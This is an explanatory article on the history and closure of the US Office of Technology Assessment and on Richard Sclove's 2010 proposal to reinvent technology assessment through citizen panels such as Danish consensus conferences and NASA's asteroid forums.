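# Richard Sclove's "Reinventing Technology Assessment" (2010) and the Office of Technology Assessment

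## What was the Office of Technology Assessment, and why did Congress close it?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an agency of the US Congress that studied the consequences of new technologies and reported on them to congressional committees. Congress created it in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. In 2010 the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, published Richard Sclove's *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, which proposed a replacement. Sclove thought well of the OTA but did not want it back in its old form, whereas most of its other admirers had spent the previous fifteen years trying to restore it.

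### What technology assessment is

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's intended, unintended and indirect consequences to inform decisions about it. Sclove illustrates the need for it with the car. Cars gave Americans the personal mobility and vast industry they expected, but also traffic jams, air pollution, suburban sprawl, tens of thousands of road deaths a year and a dependence on imported oil. By the time these problems were plain, the country had built itself around the car. No institution was assessing technologies when this system took shape in the mid-twentieth century. Sclove argues that somebody could have done it, since the critic Lewis Mumford was writing about such dangers at the time and many western European countries ended up with a more even mix of cars, public transport and bicycle lanes. The example makes a fair case that foresight was possible, but it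 is weaker evidence that an official study would have changed anything, since Mumford's warnings did not.

Some people doubted that anyone could foresee a technology's effects. In 1970 the economist Larry Ruff told a House subcommittee that human societies are too complex for any committee to trace these effects, even past ones, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. Others, especially in industry, suspected that assessment meant regulation and called it "technology arrestment". The historian Gregory Kunkle, who recounts these hearings in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995), thinks the attacks led supporters to talk less about steering technology and more about information for Congress.

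### Why Congress wanted its own agency

The idea for the Office of Technology Assessment came from Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on science and had grown worried about technology's effects on the environment. In Kunkle's account, however, the bill passed mainly because Congress distrusted the executive branch. Presidents could call on thousands of scientists, while members of Congress had to judge costly technical programmes on the word of the officials who wanted to run them. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

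The same distrust shaped the agency's design. An early version of the bill let the president appoint four members of the governing board. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected that this would give the president control of the office, and the House voted to fill the board with representatives and senators instead. It passed the amended bill 256 to 118, with Republicans almost evenly split.

In that debate, H.R. Gross, an Iowa Republican known for frugality, raised an objection that came up again later. He asked why the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress (since renamed the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), could not hire a few more people and do the job. Mosher had explained earlier in the debate that the auditors looked at programmes after the fact, while the new office would look ahead.

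### How the OTA worked

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* made the OTA's basic function to give Congress early indications of the probable good and bad effects of technologies, including physical, biological, economic, social and political effects. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set the agency's policies and appointed its director, who sat on the board without a vote. The chairmanship alternated between the chambers. The act also provided for an advisory council of ten members from outside Congress and two heads of congressional agencies, but the board sidelined the council almost at once.

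Most studies began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, but the board could also request one, as could the director after consulting the board. According to *Science and Congress* (2004), a history of the agency published in The New Atlantis, the OTA then asked for the consent of the committee's senior minority member, so that neither party could order a study to use against the other, and the board had to approve the project. A small team of staff analysts did the research and most of the writing. The agency employed between 140 and 200 people at a time and brought in perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. Many of the staff had studied more than one field, including a registered nurse with a doctorate in philosophy.

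Many of those outsiders sat on advisory panels. For each full assessment, the OTA assembled a panel of experts and stakeholders (representatives of organised interests such as industry bodies, trade unions or environmental groups). The panel for a 1993 study of the drug industry's costs and profits included drug company officials, activists and economists. Outside reviewers then commented on the draft. The finished report offered a range of policy options without recommending one. This annoyed some members of Congress who wanted a recommendation, but an agency overseen by six members from each party would have been unlikely to survive if it had taken sides.

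The OTA's study of the polygraph, or lie detector, shows the method at its most useful. A committee requested the study in 1983, and the analysts reviewed existing research rather than running their own experiments. They found no scientific support for using the test to screen personnel. In criminal investigations, it detected deception better than chance, but with error rates that could be considered significant. In 1988 Congress strictly limited employers' use of polygraphs, and The New Atlantis gives the OTA's findings a good part of the credit. The agency's reports can rarely be linked so clearly to a law. Some persuaded Congress not to act, which leaves little trace, and many dealt with matters of passing interest.

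The Congressional Research Service counted about 750 OTA publications in *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). They included a few hundred full assessments, as well as background papers and workshop proceedings, on subjects such as nuclear power, wheelchairs, municipal waste, infertility and terrorism. According to Sclove, the OTA's budget held steady at about $31 million a year in 2009 dollars from 1980 to 1995, which paid for 20 to 30 assessments annually. A typical study cost $700,000 to $1.4 million. Sclove compares these costs with the savings from two studies, one that helped the government save more than $500 million and another that helped save about $85 million. The larger figure comes from the OTA's own documentation, and two successes do not give an average return, but either amount would have covered the agency's costs for more than two years.

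### The case for closing it, and the case against

The OTA had enemies well before 1995. In its first years, board members placed their own aides on the staff. In 1977 Republicans, along with one prominent Democrat on the board, accused Senator Edward Kennedy of using the agency for his own ends, which he denied. A new director, Russell Peterson, ended the patronage soon afterwards.

The longer-lasting quarrel concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In 1984 the OTA published a background paper by a physicist under contract, who judged the prospects of a working defence too remote to base policy on. Two fuller studies followed, and the last, in 1988, was also pessimistic, concluding that the system might at best destroy "a modest fraction" of Soviet missiles. Senator Jesse Helms said that year that the OTA had lost any pretence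 of objectivity. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, replied long afterwards that the analysts had seen the technology would not work as claimed and had said so. The pessimistic findings were not in themselves evidence of bias, but the OTA had published the first paper without the usual advisory panel review, which made the accusation easy to believe.

In November 1994 Republicans won control of both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years, after a campaign that promised to cut Congress's own spending. Their leaders soon proposed to eliminate the OTA. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, argued mainly that the OTA duplicated work other organizations could do. He said that the GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research arm of the Library of Congress, each had a science capability, and that the National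 Academies, the country's leading scientific societies, could supply the rest. But he also told the House, "I admit OTA has done a good job."

Defenders answered that these bodies did different work from the OTA. Senator Daniel Inouye pointed out that the GAO consisted of auditors and accountants and that the CRS was already busy with members' requests. In Steve Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*, Roger Herdman, the OTA's last director, said Congress had understood in 1972 that advice from the executive branch or private bodies would reflect their agendas.

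The complaint about speed was more justified. Reports usually took 18 to 24 months, and Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, thought too many came after the decisions they should have informed. Former staff did not deny the delay. One, Julie Gorte, told The New Atlantis that the agency handled "termites in the basement problems" and left the "wolf at the door problems" to others. That is a reasonable defence of long studies on slow-moving subjects, but they could not help a committee that had to vote the following month.

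The budget argument was largely symbolic. The OTA cost a little over $20 million a year, about one per cent of what Congress spent on itself, but closing it let the new majority say that it had given up an entire agency. According to The New Atlantis, leading Republicans were also motivated by a belief, which they seldom admitted in public, that the OTA used scientific neutrality as cover for liberal policy. Such a motive is hard to prove, but the old anger over missile defence makes it plausible.

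The agency also had few supporters in Congress. It had worked mainly for committee chairs, so most ordinary members had no direct dealings with it, and the many newcomers elected in 1994 barely knew it existed. Kunkle, writing as the closure approached, argued that the OTA's own success had made it vulnerable. It had earned a reputation for neutrality by mostly avoiding contentious subjects and answering the questions committees asked. This made it look like an information service, which Congress already had in the CRS.

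Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, tried to save part of the agency by moving it into the CRS with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would damage the CRS, and the plan failed. Negotiators from the two chambers settled the matter on 27 July 1995, and the OTA closed on 29 September.

Congress stopped funding the OTA but did not repeal the 1972 act that founded it. The 1995 spending act, which the U.S. Code reproduces in its notes to *Congressional findings and declaration of purpose*, dealt with practical matters such as pay for dismissed staff and the disposal of the computers and library. The U.S. Code's section on the *Technology Assessment Board* (2024) still provides for six senators and six representatives. Reviving the OTA would therefore require an appropriation and new board members, but not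 a new founding law.

### Attempts at revival, 1995 to 2009

Reviving the OTA was difficult even though the legal barriers were low. In 2001 Holt introduced a bill to fund the office again at $20 million a year. It attracted 87 co-sponsors, some of them Republicans, but died in the House Science Committee without a hearing. Holt tried again in 2003 with 65 co-sponsors, and that attempt also failed.

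Congress instead set aside up to $500,000 for the GAO to conduct a pilot assessment. In November 2002, the GAO published a study of biometric technologies, such as fingerprint recognition, for border control. Studies of cybersecurity and wildfire protection followed in 2004 and 2005. Sclove found these pilots narrow because they dealt with technical feasibility and cost, and gave little or no attention to broader social or ethical effects.

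In 2004 Holt proposed $30 million for a permanent assessment centre within the GAO. The House rejected the amendment by 252 votes to 115, with 56 Democrats voting against it. Jack Kingston, a Georgia Republican who opposed the amendment, argued that other bodies already did the work, citing the hundreds of technically educated people at the National Academies, 3,273 staff at the GAO and 729 at the CRS. He said that closing the OTA had saved $274 million and that "we have not suffered because of the loss of technology assessment".

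It is hard to tell from those staff numbers whether anyone was doing the work the OTA had done. The best candidate to replace it was the National Research Council (NRC), the arm of the National Academies that ran expert studies for government. Its committees generally aimed for a consensus recommendation, whereas the OTA had laid out competing options. Peter Blair, a senior official there, told a House committee in 2006 that an average study took 18 months, after six to nine months of contracting, and that the process was less well suited to questions that depended on value judgments. The NRC was therefore no faster than the OTA, which critics had called too slow. Congress asked the Academies for more studies after the OTA closed, 59 in 1997 and 1998 compared with the usual 22 or so, but according to the Congressional Research Service the number had returned to normal by 2001–2002. The fall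 might mean that Congress did not miss the OTA, or that the Academies' reports were a poor substitute.

Rodemeyer, Sarewitz and Wilsdon, in *The Future of Technology Assessment* (2005), offered a simpler explanation for the stalemate: congressional leaders did not want to revisit their decision, and few members still serving had ever used the OTA. Party control mattered less than the OTA's supporters had hoped. Democrats held both houses by 2009, but Holt's attempt that April to restore some funding also failed. By then Congress had asked the GAO to make technology assessment a permanent function, with up to $2.5 million to start. The GAO was planning one or two studies a year, less than a tenth of the OTA's output.

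### Richard Sclove's proposal

Sclove addressed this stalemate from outside Congress. He held a master's degree in nuclear engineering and a doctorate in political science, both from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his book *Democracy and Technology* had won an award from the American Political Science Association. He had also founded the Loka Institute, a non-profit that works to align research and technology with democratically decided priorities. In 1997 he initiated the first American version of a Danish method in which a panel of laypeople questions experts and writes an advisory report. He had therefore been an advocate of the idea for years when he wrote *Reinventing Technology Assessment* in 2010.

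Sclove argues that the United States needs technology assessment again. But he says that simply restoring the OTA would bring back an agency that relied on experts and organised interests and never heard the informed views of ordinary citizens. He proposes combining expert studies with citizen panels, and starting with an independent national network instead of waiting for Congress to act.

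## What did Sclove think was wrong with the OTA?

Sclove credits the OTA with rigorous and useful reports, a review process that kept them non-partisan, and good value for money. He thinks the country was worse off without it. He attributes some of its faults to how Congress framed its requests and to the agency's caution in working between hostile parties, and he finds many of the same faults at the NRC. He also criticizes the OTA's admirers, who wanted technology to be examined critically but had shown little interest in examining the OTA that way.

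### What the reports missed

Sclove repeats the familiar complaint that reports came too slowly. In 1993 the OTA reviewed 18 of its studies and found that they took 26 months on average, although its records were poor. Defenders pointed out that committees could get advice while they waited. Sclove answers that this advice had not gone through the review that was supposed to guarantee the OTA's balance. The 1984 missile defence paper, which skipped the usual panel, had already shown the harm this could do.

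The reports could also be bland. Sclove thought the OTA's wish to look impartial led it to prefer established experts to dissidents and enthusiasts, who sometimes have new ideas. A former project director made a similar complaint in 1993, saying that the staff were not risk takers. The New Atlantis also called many of the reports "bland and dry and dull", but described most as clear and some as eloquent.

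Sclove's more serious criticism is that the OTA was timid about social and ethical effects, including those on culture, personal relationships and political life. He thinks it dealt well with technical feasibility, cost, health, the environment and national security. He gives an example from the late nineteenth century, when sewage in the drinking water was causing typhoid in American cities. State governments set up regional authorities to manage water and sewage. Health improved dramatically, but decisions moved from town governments, which ordinary people could reach, to distant bodies where the wealthy had more influence. The same happened with roads, ports, energy and telephones. Sclove says that other arrangements could have protected both health and local democracy. He argues that assessments should always consider how a technology affects the conditions for democracy, and that the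 OTA hardly ever did this.

Sclove admits exceptions. A 1985 study of office automation covered the quality of working life, including effects on women and minorities, and a 1987 paper examined technology and the Constitution. Daryl Chubin, a former OTA staff member, told Sclove that the criticism might fit the division that dealt with physical sciences and security, but not the one for health and life sciences. The New Atlantis describes an OTA report on Alzheimer's disease that followed one family through a month of searching for care. The OTA therefore did address social effects, but its treatment of them was, in Sclove's word, "uneven."

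Sclove also says that the OTA usually studied one class of technology at a time. Of the 41 studies and reports it published in 1994, he counts only one that dealt comprehensively with several kinds of technology, a study of sustainable development in poorer countries. He uses the modern sofa to illustrate how technologies can have an effect in combination. Its separate seat cushions mark out personal space, and they would hardly encourage individualism by themselves, but they do so together with private bedrooms, personal cars, individual desks and iPods.

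Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, argued in 2005 that tracing the combined effects of many technologies is impossibly complex. Sclove replies that social movements already do it by concentrating on a single value. People with disabilities have learned to examine the whole built environment for barriers, and environmentalists examine it for harm to health and nature. This is a good but partial answer, because both movements were mostly looking at things that already existed, and predicting how several new technologies will interact is harder.

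Sclove also complained that the OTA paid little attention to how one person's choice changes another's. Someone might decide against a power mower because of the noise. Once the neighbours have bought power mowers, the noise is there anyway, so that person buys one too, and the street becomes louder than anyone wanted. Similarly, the danger from cars puts people off cycling.

Sclove blames some of these gaps on routine. The OTA never tied itself to one method of analysis, but it settled on a single procedure for preparing reports and assembling panels. It did not keep up with academic research on technology and society, or with new methods from Europe, such as panels of laypeople. Sclove's proposal depends on his criticism that the OTA lacked any informed view from ordinary citizens.

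### How values shape an assessment

The argument for that charge begins with the choice of what to study, because data alone cannot settle which effects of a technology matter enough. According to Sclove, the OTA routinely looked at efficiency, productivity, economic growth, health and safety, the environment and national security. Most people care about these things, but they are still values, and some scholars dispute the pursuit of growth. In a shorter article published later in 2010, Sclove asks why an agency should always consider productivity but not work satisfaction, parenting, race relations or the power of corporations over workers and towns. He doesn't object to the OTA using values, but he does object that it failed to say so and favoured some over others without giving a reason.

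Sclove argues that inviting experts who disagree with each other does not solve the problem, because they still have much in common. Specialists in a field tend to want more funding for it and less government interference in it. They are usually well educated, affluent and well connected, and until recently most were white men. He also suspects they have an unconscious motive to play down ethical questions, because their influence rests on technical knowledge and they have no special authority on ethics. If he is right, a panel can disagree strongly and still not raise a concern that is common outside it. Its report will then cover fewer effects and policy options than it appears to.

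Sclove's claim that choosing questions involves values is hard to dispute. His claim about experts is weaker because it generalises about their motives. He supports it mainly with controversies over nuclear power, hazardous waste and genetic engineering, in which officials and technical committees often reduced people's objections to a narrow calculation of risk. These cases show that the pattern exists, but not how often it occurred in the OTA's panels.

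Conservatives had also accused the OTA of presenting values as neutral analysis, but for different reasons. Former staff told The New Atlantis that the office was "80 to 90 percent Democratic". One said that analysts who disliked an idea would find every valid technical objection to it but no evidence for why it might succeed. Sclove thought the OTA took growth and efficiency too much for granted, while Republicans thought it was too favorable to government. Both could be right, but a few recollections don't show how much these leanings affected hundreds of publications.

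The OTA's defenders thought it was right to supply facts and leave value judgments to elected politicians. Francesca Grifo of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Congress in February 2010 that the agency had been "both authoritative and credible" because it left out value judgments. Rush Holt had argued in 2006 that every member of Congress was already aware of the social, moral and political sides of an issue, but that they fled from the scientific side.

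Sclove answers that many social effects are indirect, and politicians cannot weigh effects nobody has pointed out to them. He imagines earlier generations asking only the usual questions about cost, safety and security throughout the Industrial Revolution. He argues that the world would now be somewhat cleaner and safer, but nobody would have noticed the arrival of the suburb, the nuclear family or the modern corporation. This is a fair reply to Holt, but it does not show that a different kind of assessment would have foreseen those changes.

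The OTA also had a practical reason to appear neutral. Sclove cites the political scientist Bruce Bimber, who argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the agency adopted neutrality as a "political survival strategy to ward off critics" rather than as a professional standard. Its experts had opinions, but the agency chose not to share them. John Gibbons, who directed the OTA from 1979 to 1993, said the agency sometimes offered an even number of policy options so that no middle one would look like the favourite.

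If Bimber is right, the OTA could not safely have stated its values, as Sclove wanted. Doing so might have improved its analysis, but it would also have given its opponents a reason to close the agency. Neutrality had helped the OTA survive until it was closed in 1995.

### Stakeholders and laypeople

Some former OTA staff thought the criticism unfair because the office did consult people other than experts. Chubin, who read a draft of Sclove's report, called the charge that the OTA had no citizen participation "outrageous" and said that its process "was nothing if not participatory". By his account, the most damaging criticism of an OTA report was that it had ignored a stakeholder.

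The OTA's own 1993 review was less favourable. It found that about a third of the 18 reports did a very good or excellent job of analysing stakeholders' positions, and that another third did only a poor or fair job. Fred Wood, another former staff member, wrote in 1997 that consulting stakeholders could take a long time and still fail to achieve balance, and he recommended experiments with other forms of participation. The OTA had tried a few, but they remained exceptions. A 1976 study included an early attempt to involve laypeople, and a 1991 study of adolescent health had an advisory panel of 21 people aged 10 to 19.

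Sclove's main objection is that even a perfectly balanced panel could miss some of the social effects of technology. He points out that several twentieth-century technologies made American neighbours less likely to meet and talk: window screens, private cars, suburban streets without pavements, and home air conditioning. He imagines the OTA studying them in advance with a typical advisory panel. The consumer representative would ask about cost, convenience and safety, the trade unionist about wages and job security, the environmentalist about air pollution, and the estate agents' representative about zoning rules. These concerns are all reasonable, but nobody on the panel would be responsible for pointing out that neighbours may stop talking to each other.

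Sclove quotes a 2008 NRC study that gives the general reason. Some interests are widespread and important in total, but no organised group holds them strongly enough to campaign for them. Economists call this the problem of collective action. A process built around organised groups will tend to miss such interests however many groups it includes.

The example is persuasive about stakeholders but less so about laypeople. Sclove calls it "quasi-hypothetical", since no such panel met, and no lay panel considered the question either. Ordinary families at the time might have been as pleased with air conditioning as its manufacturers were. Sclove takes the effect on neighbours from the historian Kenneth Jackson, so at least one expert noticed it, if only in hindsight. Elsewhere in the report, Sclove concedes that involving laypeople does not guarantee attention to indirect social effects.

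Like Sclove, Sadowski (2015) criticised the OTA for failing to build enough participation into its work. The criticism, in *Office of Technology Assessment*, is based on a public values framework, which judges an institution by how well it serves values that the public shares. Sadowski also paid more attention than Sclove to the agency's origins, tracing them to federal reports from 1929 onwards, and treated the OTA as a blueprint for politically accountable assessment. The two critiques are not wholly independent, because Sadowski wrote *Technology Assessment in the USA* with David Guston, a colleague at Arizona State University who had been one of the peer reviewers of Sclove's report. In Europe, Thomas Petermann reviewed the report in *Eine „nationale TA-Kapazität für die USA“* (2011) for the German technology assessment journal TATuP.

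### Two comparisons with lay panels

Sclove compares expert and lay reports on the same subjects to find out whether laypeople consider what experts miss. In 1988 the OTA published a study of research to map the human genome, the full set of human genetic material. A year later, a Danish panel of 15 laypeople questioned experts and reported on the same subject.

The OTA's summary described "the core issue" as how to divide resources between genome research and other biomedical work. The ethics chapter was the shortest in the report, at 11 of 218 pages. Sclove found nothing of substance from that chapter in the 15-page summary, which was generally the only part that members of Congress or their staff read. The Danish report opened with social and ethical concerns and returned to them on almost every page.

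The two reports also differed in tone. The OTA remarked that culture would always influence what people considered genetically normal. The Danish panel recalled the eugenics of the 1930s and feared that parents might one day seek an abortion because a fetus was colour-blind or left-handed. Fourteen of its 15 members wanted a law against screening for such conditions in most circumstances. The panel supported basic genetic research but also wanted studies of the social consequences of science and of how genes and environment interact.

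Sclove considers the comparison generous to the OTA, because the study came from one of the divisions that staff thought best at ethics. But it was also unfair to the OTA, whose job was to give Congress options without recommending any. The Danish organisers had asked their panel for a judgment, so the panel was bound to sound more decisive. The page count is also a little misleading. Danish lay reports were usually 15 to 30 pages long, so the OTA may have written nearly as much about ethics as the panel did, inside a much longer document. The omission from the summary is better evidence, because it affected what Congress actually read. Sclove grants that the OTA provided far more technical detail and depth.

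Sclove uses the second comparison to try to rule out the possibility that Danes are unusual. In 2006 an NRC committee and a lay panel in Boston both reported on biomonitoring, the measurement of industrial chemicals in people's bodies. This time the experts discussed ethical issues throughout, including in their summary. Sclove suggests this was because the committee included public health specialists, who are more used to such questions.

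The NRC committee and the Boston panel both wanted to protect the people who gave samples, but the committee often left the difficult questions to further research, while the panel answered them. The panel wanted a law to keep test results from employers and insurers unless the person agreed in writing, and it did not want industry to dominate the oversight boards. If people's exposure to a chemical was rising, the panel wanted action to reduce it even when the health effects were uncertain. The committee seemed to Sclove more concerned with avoiding public alarm.

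Thomas Burke, who chaired the NRC committee, said the panel had shown that "the public can really understand the issues". Burke had himself helped to oversee the Boston event as a member of its steering committee.

The Boston case is weaker evidence about the OTA than the Danish one, because the NRC, unlike the OTA, sought consensus. Roger Herdman, a former OTA director who later worked at the National Academies, told The New Atlantis that the Academies sometimes deliberately kept people with conflicting views off a panel.

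Sclove chose and interpreted both cases himself, and he acknowledges that his readings are partly subjective. Two pairs of reports also cannot establish a general rule. However, he cites research on lay panels about genetically modified food in six countries, which found that participants raised social and ethical concerns too. It is therefore reasonable to expect a lay panel to give ethics a prominent place.

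Neither comparison shows that the laypeople had better judgment. Whether to ban screening for left-handedness depends on disputed values, and Sclove leaves readers to decide which report they prefer. The comparisons also don't measure influence, since a report can put ethics first and have no effect.

### Could experts state their values openly?

The Boston comparison also suggests a remedy that needs no laypeople. If public health specialists made the NRC committee more attentive to ethics, Congress could ask for a wider range of experts and let them publish their disagreements. Sclove favours something similar where values conflict sharply, such as rival teams, majority and minority reports, or reports that set out several declared viewpoints. The OTA had come close to this in its 1994 study of sustainable development, whose advisers included critics of conventional economics such as Herman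 Daly.

In 2003, Granger Morgan, an engineer and policy scholar, and two colleagues rejected the idea of rival ideological teams. They said it would not work in Congress and that every assessment should aim for balance and neutrality. Morgan accepted that no analysis is free of values, but compared the ideal to living without sin, which people try to do even though nobody succeeds. Sclove thinks this ideal does harm because it discourages analysts from asking questions that would occur only to someone with a particular value in mind. Morgan was probably right about the politics, because a report with a chapter for each outlook might just give each party the chapter it already agreed with.

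Reports that openly presented analyses based on different values would still solve the problem of hidden values, since readers could see which values lay behind each analysis. They could also be less narrow, if those choosing the experts looked widely enough. Sclove replies that even experts who are frank about their values have different lives and concerns from the rest of the population, so they cannot represent it.

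Organisers sometimes put a scientist from an unrelated field on a lay panel, and Sclove says that an astrophysicist can act as a citizen as well as anyone when the subject is genetics. If so, lay panels pay attention to ethics because of the role that the organisers give them, and experts might pay more attention to it in a similar role. But experts still could not tell Congress what a cross-section of the public would think after studying the subject. Sclove's argument therefore supports hearing from citizens more strongly than it supports the claim that only citizens can correct the experts' bias.

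## How do citizen panels assess a technology, and how well do they do it?

In participatory technology assessment, a diverse group of laypeople learns about a technology, deliberates and reports its judgment. The best-known method is the consensus conference. The Danish Board of Technology, an agency that assessed technologies for the Danish parliament, developed it in the late 1980s. Sclove compared two lay panels with expert bodies, one on the human genome and one on biomonitoring, and both panels were consensus conferences.

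### How a consensus conference works

According to Sclove, the board first looks for a topic that concerns the public, will soon come before parliament and involves disputed science as well as ethics. The toxicity of a single chemical would be too narrow, and a national environmental strategy too broad. Past conferences have covered food irradiation, infertility, electronic identity cards and the future of the private car.

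The board then appoints a steering committee of people with different interests. A typical committee might have an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist, someone from a public interest group and one of the board's project managers. The committee oversees the conference and checks the background paper that the panel will read.

The board advertises for panel members in newspapers or writes to a random sample of 2,000 people. Volunteers send in a page about themselves and why they want to take part. Usually 100 to 200 people reply, and the board picks about 15 who roughly reflect the Danish population and have no special knowledge of the topic or interest in it. Panels have included factory workers, homemakers and refuse collectors as well as graduates.

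The panel meets on two weekends before the public event. On the first, a neutral facilitator helps the panel discuss the background paper and start writing questions. The board uses these questions to choose the experts, who include ethicists, social scientists and stakeholders as well as technical specialists. On the second, the panel reads more and refines its questions. The board then asks the experts to prepare short answers in plain language.

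The public forum lasts four days and takes place in the parliament building. On the first day each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes and answers questions. On the second day the panel cross-examines the experts, who then leave. The panel spends the rest of that day and all of the third writing its report, with only secretarial and editing help from the staff. On the last day the experts may correct factual errors but not comment on anything else, and the panel presents its report to the press.

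Despite the name, the panel does not have to reach a consensus. Danish reports often list points on which the panel disagreed, and a 1993 Dutch panel on animal biotechnology published separate majority and minority opinions. The board took the term "consensus conference" from the US National Institutes of Health, which used it for meetings of medical experts.

### What the Danish panels changed

Sclove credits the conferences of the late 1980s with influencing three decisions of the Danish parliament. Parliament limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance, left genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme, and banned the irradiation of all food except dry spices. The researcher Simon Joss interviewed members of parliament and found that they generally valued the conferences and that several kept the reports on their office shelves.

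These effects are plausible, but the panels were probably one influence among several, and it is hard to say how much they contributed. The board chose topics that parliament was about to consider, so legislation might well have followed a conference whatever the panel said. The board also paid for more than 600 local debates on biotechnology in the same period. Sclove does not show what parliament would have done without the panels, and some of his evidence comes from the board's own director.

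About 35 per cent of Danes had heard of the conferences by 1995, which is a lot for an advisory procedure involving 15 people at a time. But when Sclove wrote, the board had held none since 2005, because it could no longer afford them after parliament cut its budget.

### Trials in the United States

Sclove counts at least 16 American trials of European participatory methods from 1997 onwards. Almost all were university research projects with few ties to policymakers.

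The first on a national scale was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008. CNS-ASU, a centre at Arizona State University that studied nanotechnology in society, ran it with North Carolina State University. Its subject was human enhancement, the use of technologies such as nanotechnology and biotechnology to radically increase people's abilities. The organisers chose 74 people from a pool of applicants at six sites across the country and gave them a 61-page background document. The group at each site met in person for one weekend at the start of the month and another at the end. In between, people from all six sites joined nine two-hour online sessions, where they typed questions to experts and compared concerns. Each group then wrote its own recommendations. All six groups doubted that government regulation would be effective, and five thought that treating disease should come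 before enhancement.

The participants also became more cautious. NC State's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* reports that 82 per cent were at least somewhat certain beforehand that the benefits outweighed the risks, and 66 per cent were afterwards. In a group of 74, that is a net change of about a dozen people, and most still expected more benefit than harm. This suggests that people were willing to revise their opinions, but it does not show that the later opinions were wiser, or whether the reading, the experts or the discussion caused the change.

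The forum had little prospect of affecting policy. Its recruiters had told people they would make recommendations for policymakers, but according to *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, the forum had no formal link to policymakers' decisions. Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, found that most participants regarded the forum as a research project and did not expect it to have much political effect. The organisers did brief Congress, and Sclove sees signs that they influenced the wording of a 2009 Senate bill on nanotechnology. But that wording called for more public deliberation and did not take up what the panels had said about enhancement.

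World Wide Views on Global Warming, which the Danish board coordinated in 2009, gave up some depth to reach far more people. On 26 September about 4,000 people at 44 sites in 38 countries read the same information, discussed it for a day and voted on the same questions about that December's United Nations climate talks. Eighty-nine per cent wanted rich countries to cut their emissions by 2020 to at least 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels, as did 87 per cent of the American participants. Sclove, who was an adviser to the project, calls its influence groundbreaking and cites a November report by its staff that ministries in eight countries were taking the results seriously. Because the report came before the talks began, it is evidence that ministries paid attention to the results, but not that the project affected the outcome.

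### The NASA forums

ECAST, the independent network that Sclove's report proposed, adapted this format for NASA in 2014. These forums are the best American test of the idea because NASA had a decision to make. Mahmud Farooque of ECAST and Jason Kessler, who ran part of the project at NASA, describe it in *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023).

NASA's Asteroid Initiative was meant to find dangerous asteroids and work out how to stop them. It also included a mission to bring asteroid material into orbit around the moon, where astronauts could study it. NASA had to choose between capturing a whole small asteroid (Option A) and taking a boulder from a larger one (Option B). It asked ECAST to hold the forums earlier than planned so that it would have the results before choosing.

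Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues (2015) describe the method in *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative*. ECAST advertised in the press and online, and 466 people applied. The organisers selected a group that roughly matched the populations of Arizona and Massachusetts, and gave low priority to anyone with ties to NASA or space advocacy. In November, 98 people attended a one-day forum in Phoenix and 88 attended one in Boston. They watched a planetarium show and then had four sessions on different topics. In each session they watched a short video, talked in groups of six to eight with a trained facilitator, asked NASA experts questions and voted.

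About 88 per cent of participants wanted space telescopes to look for asteroids. Many struggled with using nuclear explosives against an asteroid, but it was still the most common choice overall. On the mission, 76 per cent preferred Option B, with 91 per cent choosing it in Boston and only 62 per cent in Phoenix. This gap between the cities supports Tomblin and colleagues' caution against treating the results as the views of the American public.

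According to Farooque, NASA's specialists found the participants' reasons more persuasive than the voting figures. Groups that favoured Option B, for example, said that it relied on proven technology, gave NASA more control over which asteroid to use and was more likely to help defend the planet.

NASA's leaders received a summary in December 2014 and later chose Option B. The forums' results were not among the formal criteria for the decision. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, said that public support was not the deciding factor but may have "pushed it over the threshold". Johnson had expected the participants to pick B, which NASA's own people thought was the most logical approach. The forums seem to have strengthened a choice that the agency was already inclined to make. This case doesn't show what NASA would have done if the public had disagreed.

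The initiative ended in 2017, and NASA held no more forums of this kind. Kessler thinks the forums had depended on a budget, support from the agency's leaders and someone inside the agency willing to take the risk. Farooque says other federal agencies have since paid for much larger exercises but have not used them to make decisions about their programmes. The range of subjects has continued to widen. CSPO (2022), a policy centre at Arizona State University, describes forums on human genome editing in Boston, Phoenix and Waco, and another online, which the National Institutes of Health supported.

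### Cost and speed

Sclove's report gives the total cost and the cost per participant of several exercises. The last column below shows the cost per participant divided by the number of days participants met in person.

| Exercise | Participants | Days in person | Total cost | Per participant | Per participant per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical European consensus conference | 16 | 7 to 8 | $290,000 | $18,000 | about $2,400 |
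| National Citizens' Technology Forum, 2008 | 74 | 6 | $500,000 | $6,700 | about $1,100 |
| World Wide Views on Global Warming, 2009 | 4,000 | 1 | $3.5 million | $900 | $900 |

World Wide Views cost a twentieth as much per person as a consensus conference, but much of the difference is because it lasted only a day. Per person per day, a consensus conference cost less than three times as much. World Wide Views also relied heavily on volunteers, and Sclove estimates that with full funding it would have cost about $1,100 per person.

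An American consensus conference with 24 laypeople would cost $400,000 to $800,000, because of longer journeys and more spending on publicity. That is a little over half the price of an OTA study. But an OTA study provided new analysis and a long, detailed report, while a consensus conference produces a short statement of what informed laypeople think, using expert knowledge that others have already paid for. Congress could not have replaced OTA studies with consensus conferences to save money.

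The same difference makes panels faster. Sclove says that participatory methods usually take 2 to 12 months, compared with about two years for an OTA report. They normally don't commission new research or need lengthy peer review. He admits that building a network that can run panels in several places can take a year or more, and that a panel may conclude that more expert research is needed.
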